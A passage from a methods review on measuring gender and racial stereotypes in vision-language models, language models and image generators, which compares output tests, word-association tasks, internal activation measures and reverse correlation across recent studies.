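Models can also stereotype people when they aren't asked to choose between traits. *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models on photographs of 40 Black and White men and women with neutral expressions. Each model wrote 50 short stories about each person's typical day. The researchers compared embeddings of the stories to measure how similar the stories were.

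All four models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, and the stories were more uniform for faces that people considered more typical of their gender. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, three models wrote more uniform stories about White people than about Black people.

The topics showed fewer consistent differences. All four models mentioned basketball more often for Black people than for White people, but no topic differed consistently between women and men. Counting stereotyped topics would therefore not have shown that the stories about women were more uniform, and neither would a classification image, because it is an average.

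The study had only ten faces per group, and one unusual face could affect hundreds of stories. Lee and colleagues also used a single prompt, chosen from more than 50 because it worked in every model without triggering refusals. Other prompts might bring out different topics.

### Physical descriptions in words

Language models can show similar associations without seeing a face. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, introduced GAPA, a dataset of 316 physical attributes, such as "a chiseled jawline", taken from language models, human participants and novels. In 14,706 ratings, 304 people in the United States judged how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each attribute. They associated 53% of the attributes significantly more with one gender than with the others.

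The researchers put the same question to 16 language models. Claude Opus 4.6 matched people most closely, with ratings that correlated with the human averages at 0.669, while GPT-OSS-20B reached only 0.173. The models generally matched human ratings less well for men than for women or non-binary people. They also used the middle of the seven-point scale more often than people did and rarely gave a 6 or 7.

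Ratings compressed into a narrow range can hide how strong an association is, though they may still show its direction. For example, a model that rates one description 4 and another 3 might choose the first every time in a forced choice. The forced choices would make this preference easier to see, but they could also make it look stronger than it is.

Gemini 3 Flash and several open models with assistant training refused mainly when asked about non-binary people. Versions of the open models without that training seldom refused. Some refusals took the form of the lowest rating, 1, which an analyst could mistake for a judgment that the attribute was very unlikely. Assistant training generally brought the open models' ratings closer to people's, but did not consistently improve how well they ranked the attributes.

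The source of the attributes also affected the results. For attributes that people had supplied, the human ratings for women and men correlated at −0.61, so attributes rated higher for one tended to be rated lower for the other. For attributes from novels, the correlation was 0.27. A researcher who used only the first list would conclude that physical descriptions divide sharply by gender, which the second list does not support.

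The same problem affects reverse correlation with written descriptions. Choosing the attributes in a description by coin toss can make them statistically independent, but it cannot remove the model's associations between them. If a model favours people with broad shoulders as managers, it may be treating broad shoulders as a sign that the person is a man.

### When the background produces the bias

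Photographs of women and men often differ in more than gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined four collections of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias. They trained a program to guess a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture, and it was right 71% to 81% of the time. Another, given only the background, was right 58% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

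To see how this can distort a test, suppose that a model ignores gender but says that 60% of people photographed in offices could be managers, and 20% of people photographed in kitchens. The proportion of "yes" answers for a gender g is

P(yes | g) = the sum over backgrounds b of P(yes | b) × P(b | g)

If 70% of the men and 40% of the women are in offices, the model outputs "yes" for 48% of the men and 36% of the women. The 12-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the backgrounds. Users with similar photographs would see the same gap, so it is a real difference in treatment. However, it does not show that the model associates managers with men.

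Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs and measured how much the gender gap changed. Covering 10% of the objects changed the gap by an average of 20.1% in LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model. On one collection, slightly blurring the background changed that model's gap by 166%. A large percentage can mislead when the original gap is small, since 166% of one percentage point is less than two points. But covering objects also changed how the models ranked, moving Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased on one collection.

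Changing the lighting, which was only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, had much less effect. This supports the explanation that objects and backgrounds distorted the original results. But covering an object or blurring a background also removes information, so the edited photographs may not show the true gender gap.

### Designed and random variation

Random variation can prevent this kind of distortion. If a researcher assigns backgrounds by coin toss, women and men appear in offices equally often and the false gap disappears, apart from chance differences. Adding pixel noise to a fixed base image gives tighter control, because the clothes and background stay the same on every trial.

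Randomization can separate the effects of facial features only when those features vary independently, and in generated faces they often do not. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) asked eight generators for portraits and changed only the emotion word in the prompt. The demographic groups that appeared changed too, so choosing the emotion words at random would not separate expression from demographic group.

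Researchers can also misinterpret a real preference revealed by random noise, even when they have correctly identified which pixels matter. A dark patch along the jaw might look like a beard to one person and a shadow to another. If CLIP responds to lighting, its classification image could contain shadows that human raters mistake for masculine features.

A designed experiment can separate these explanations by adding a beard while keeping the lighting constant, then changing the lighting on a beardless face. It can also include combinations that random variation rarely produces, and show whether a feature has opposite effects at different ages or in different groups.

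A designed test of one known feature also takes fewer trials than reverse correlation. Suppose a feature accounts for 1% of the variation in an observer's preferences, and the observer's internal noise equals the external noise. Under the linear model, a designed test with faces four standard deviations apart on that feature would need about 360 trials to find an effect three standard errors from zero, while reverse correlation would need about 2,830.

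But those 2,830 trials, about as many as eight designed tests would need, would also estimate every other feature that varied just as precisely. With many features, some will look important by chance. Among the 4,092 numbers in the usual face noise, about 11 would lie more than three standard errors from zero even if the observer chose at random, so the researcher would need new trials to check them.

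Random variation is useful mainly because it can reveal features that nobody thought to test. Hausladen and colleagues varied six attributes, but the largest differences in CLIP's judgments were between faces that matched on all six and differed only in identity. Their experiment could not show which features of these faces caused the differences. Varying faces at random within a single demographic group could help identify those features.

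## Where output tests disagree with indirect and internal measures

Searching for unknown associations is worthwhile only if ordinary tests miss some. Several studies describe models that pass standard tests but show stereotypes on an indirect test or an internal measure. In some of these cases, however, a better output test would also have revealed the association.

### Word association and relative decisions

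In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. On BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also wrote about different social groups with similar sentiment and treated them almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

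The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two new tasks, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the word-association task, a model receives a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices, for example, and must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

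A score of 1 means a perfectly stereotyped list, 0 means no association and −1 means the reverse stereotype. In one published answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned "black" to all eight unpleasant words and "white" to all eight pleasant ones, which scores 1.

In the relative decision task, the model writes short profiles of two people and then divides two roles between them. For example, GPT-4 described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and recommended one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It usually gave Julia the wedding workshop.

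When results were averaged over the eight models, 19 of the 21 tests showed a significant bias on each task. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names in word association, and Buddhism and body weight in decisions. Not all the biases were negative stereotypes, since one on each task favoured gay people. The average score, calculated from the reported test statistics, was 0.42 standard deviations from neutral for word association and 0.22 for decisions. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-association prompts.

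Bai and colleagues also tested whether word association predicts decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, each one-point rise in the word-association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of a discriminatory decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. But the two tasks had matching content, and GPT-4's first answer was in its context when it made the decision, so it may have made the decision consistent with that answer. The experiment does not show that the score predicts decisions in a separate conversation.

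GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100% of the time. A model can approve of everyone when it answers yes-or-no questions, but not when it has to choose between people. Reverse correlation also makes the model choose, so researchers would need to check whether a plain comparison reveals the same association.

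A similar gap appears for transgender people. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

### Why assistant training can widen the gap

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model Llama 3 70B before and after assistant training, using 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. Explicit prompts asked the model how much it agreed with such a link. Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

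| Stereotyped answers | Before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts (50% is neutral) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Assistant training therefore reduced open agreement with the stereotypes but made the stereotyped pairings more common. This may be because "black" and "white" can refer to colours as well as races. When Sun and colleagues replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. When they made clear that the words meant colours, it did so 93.6% of the time, almost the same as in the original task. The trained model apparently treated the words as colours, so its training against racial stereotypes had little effect.

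The researchers looked for this inside the network using activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. They copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a hidden word meant race or colour. They then measured how much more the probability of "color" rose than that of "race". For the trained model, the difference was 0.188 with the original prompts, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours and −0.345 with names. For the untrained version, all three were close to zero.

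If the model makes stereotyped pairings because it fails to represent race, making it represent race should reduce them. Sun and colleagues replaced the model's activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", and stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that used the words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%.

The activation swap is good evidence that how the model interprets the words affects its answers. The further training is weaker evidence, because its examples discussed racial disparities and might have made the model more cautious about race in general. The 8B model also agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, so, unlike the 70B model, it was not explicitly unbiased.

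It is also debatable whether pairing the colour black with unpleasant words is racial bias. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. This matters for the results of Bai and colleagues, who found their strongest racial bias with the word "black" and smaller effects with African names.

Reverse correlation has a similar problem. If a model picks the darker of two noisy faces as the criminal, it may associate crime with dark skin or just with darkness. An experiment that varies skin tone and lighting separately could distinguish these explanations.

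### A female signal that fades before the answer

Bai and colleagues compared word-association scores with scores computed from embeddings. The two correlated at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. The team could not access GPT-4's embeddings, so they used those of other OpenAI models. With open models, researchers can examine the same network that produces the answers.

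In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four vision-language models on more than 800 generated images of people in 15 occupations. The figures were faceless or obscured, and a human annotator removed any image that revealed the person's gender. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually describing the person as male. They then asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. The table gives the percentage of "male" answers for six occupations.

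| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The question named "male" first, so a preference for the first option may have added to the male answers, but it cannot explain the differences between occupations. Those differences also show that the outputs still carried some female associations. Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for none of the firefighters but for 28% of the babysitters. The figure for hairdressers was only 12%, the same as for scientists, so comparing occupations would have missed the association between hairdressers and women.

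The researchers' internal measure, the Latent Association Leaning Score, uses lists of female words such as "mother" and male words such as "father". It converts the activations for each patch of the image into the space of the model's text embeddings and finds the k nearest words:

score = (number of female words − number of male words) / k

If 14 of the 20 nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores, and the researchers calculate it at successive layers of the network.

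For firefighters and construction workers, the male signal lasted throughout the network. For nurses and makeup artists, the female signal peaked about three-quarters of the way through, then weakened but stayed female. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, a weaker female signal appeared midway and fell sharply by the final layer, in several cases becoming slightly male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found no occupation that combined a male signal with mostly female answers.

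Qwen2-VL already showed a milder form of the fading before assistant training, so that training was not the main cause. When the model received only the name of an occupation, without an image, the female signal instead grew stronger towards the output.

The measure passed several checks. Shuffling the male and female labels on the words removed 98% of the signal, and scenes without people scored close to zero. A separate classifier, trained on images of visible men and women, scored the ambiguous images, and its scores correlated with the measure at 0.52. The researchers also removed a gender direction from Qwen2-VL's activations at layer 16. With only 20 images per occupation, "female" answers fell from 13 to six for nurses and from 12 to eight for preschool teachers. In another test, adding a female direction turned male answers into female ones, while a random change of the same size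 did not.

These interventions suggest that the signal midway through the network affects the answer, but they do not show that its later fading causes the male default. The model computes its answer at the end of the text, using information that earlier layers have collected from the image patches. Whatever remains at those patches after the final layer cannot affect the answer. A drop in the signal that begins earlier could affect it, but the researchers have not identified how.

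Colour also affects the score. Nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female signal of nurses in blue, and a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers. Part of a florist's female signal may therefore come from the colours in the picture. The score also depends on the accuracy of the conversion into text embeddings, which the researchers have not fully tested.

Reverse correlation could help here, because a model that labels every babysitter male might still consistently choose the more feminine of two faces as the babysitter. But if its internal association between babysitters and women never affected any answer, reverse correlation wouldn't detect it either.

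### Do word-association tasks measure bias?

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) argues that word-association tasks follow the logic of the Implicit Association Test and need only a model's outputs. But the human test measures reaction times, while researchers ask models for the pairings outright. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly.

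The instruction is also odd, since neither Julia nor Ben is a correct answer for "office". The list plainly contains two kinds of words, so a model might sort them by the stereotype because that is the most obvious way to complete the exercise. A perfectly sorted list of 16 words would then reflect one sorting rule rather than 16 separate associations.

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested this objection by giving the task to forty people. Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages. Participants matched six Straattaal words and six standard Dutch words with names typical of people with or without a migration background. Each person did this four times with different names and instructions.

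The average score was 0.84, and 100 of the 160 lists (63%) were perfectly stereotyped. If people had decided about each word separately, with the same probability every time, only about 37% of lists would have been perfect at that average. Differences between people could explain some of the excess, but it also fits Oldenhof and colleagues' suggestion that participants noticed the two groups of words and applied one rule. They conclude that the task mainly measures explicit attitudes. People's scores did not correlate significantly with their direct ratings, which fits this conclusion less well, but so many scores were at or near the maximum that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

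Among seven language models, word-association scores correlated with direct ratings at 0.58 when the prompt did not name the groups. The association was also plain in the direct ratings. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the two varieties about 50 points apart on ethnicity, compared with 45 for people. In this case, the indirect test revealed little that a direct question would have missed. But developers have less reason to train models to hide associations about who speaks Straattaal than associations about crime or competence.

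The scores also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word-association task on 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
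| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearer of the two large reductions, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

They then repeated the task with words such as "cause", which people rate as neutral but usually use about bad things. Reasoning made no significant difference to these pairings, so it did not weaken word associations in general. GPT and Claude may instead have recognised the social stereotypes while reasoning and avoided them. The scores for skin tone hardly changed, perhaps because words such as "dark" and "light" have other meanings. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that training against racial stereotypes has less effect when a word is ambiguous.

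A word-association score is evidence of how a model pairs words under one instruction and setting. It doesn't establish that the model holds a belief or would make the same association elsewhere. Like a template built from noisy faces, the score needs support from the model's behaviour on an ordinary task in a separate conversation.

### Whether better output tests are enough

Researchers can also respond to these disagreements by improving the output tests. A model that answers "cannot tell" to BBQ questions may still produce stereotypes when it writes freely, so researchers can collect thousands of stories and look for patterns.

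Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then recorded the character's other attributes, including age, religion and occupation. The researchers kept statistically significant associations that also had a lift of at least 2:

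lift of b given a = P(b given a) / P(b)

A lift of 2 means attribute b appears twice as often in stories about people with attribute a as in the stories overall. The researchers found 1,580 associations and asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate how harmful they were. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations the raters considered harmful. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and in stories from 12 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish.

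Standard tests had missed these harmful associations. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, scores 99.7% on the bias benchmark BBQ. When the researchers asked, the models rated some of the associations in their own stories as harmful. About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so a stereotype that seems hidden in English may be easy to find in another language.

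The lift threshold can exclude strong associations with common attributes, because lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the attribute's overall frequency. GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its main characters women, so the lift for "woman" could reach only about 1.67. Even if it had made every secretary a woman, the association would not have counted. The method also considers only 79 attribute values, so it can discover unexpected pairings of those values but not traits missing from the list.

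In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) looked for associations without using a fixed list of traits. They had three small open models write stories about people of different genders, races and religions in 87 locations, such as schools and hospitals. Another language model extracted descriptions of each character. The researchers then merged similar descriptions and tested which ones varied between groups. They found hundreds of associations per group, including some that testers might not have listed, such as a link between Black characters and entrepreneurship.

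Many of these associations may be due to chance. The method keeps a description if its frequency differs between groups at the 5% significance level, and the published procedure has no stated correction for the number of tests. About 50 of every 1,000 descriptions unrelated to group would pass. The method then assigns a description to any group where it is more common than in the group where it is rarest, so with four groups it can assign the same description to three. Repeating the test on new stories would show which associations are real.

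Pan and colleagues also had one model write stories from internal activations copied from another prompt. This produced more associations for gender but far fewer for religion; for Muslims, the number fell from 832 to 318. Access to a model's internals therefore does not always reveal more than its ordinary outputs do.

The explicit requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench* are useful when a stereotype is so strong that an image generator produces it every time. Qwen-Image generated a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still generated a man in every sampled image when the prompt specified a woman. Dai and colleagues had not used Stable Diffusion 3 to select the scenes. Its gap in success rates between stereotyped and opposite requests grew from zero to 58.6 percentage points as the default became stronger.

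All these scenes came from stereotypes that people had already recorded, so *IMPLICIT-Bench* cannot discover new ones. When default images looked unstereotyped, its results gave little sign of a hidden tendency toward the known stereotypes.

### What reverse correlation would have to add

To add to what word-association and relative decision tasks show, reverse correlation would have to find an association that nobody had put into the test, such as a preference for managers with a particular jaw or brow.

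Generated stories can reveal unexpected traits, but only if the traits appear in the text and the analysis detects them. The case for reverse correlation is therefore strongest when a visual feature affects a model's choices but rarely appears in its text. Researchers would also have to check whether an ordinary comparison of portraits reveals the same feature with less effort.

Unlike internal measures, reverse correlation works on commercial systems that return only answers. It can be tested on open models, where researchers can also measure internal signals. Suppose a model's internal signal associates babysitters with women, but its guesses about a babysitter's gender are male. If that signal still influences the model's choices between faces, the "babysitter" template should contain feminine features.

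To detect a hidden stereotype in an image generator, reverse correlation would have to reveal an association that appears neither in the generator's default images nor in those it makes in response to explicit requests. The choices used in the test would have to come from the generator's own scores, and researchers would need evidence that those scores relate to the images it produces.

A direct comparison would give each method the same number of queries. *StereoTales* used 2,844 stories per model in each language. By the trial-budget formula, if a perfectly consistent observer made 2,844 choices, its template would correlate with the true one at 0.55 with the usual face noise, or at 0.97 with generated faces that varied in 100 independent ways. To test whether reverse correlation adds anything useful, researchers could then predict the model's decisions about new portraits from the other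 tests' results, and measure how much the predictions improve when they add the template.
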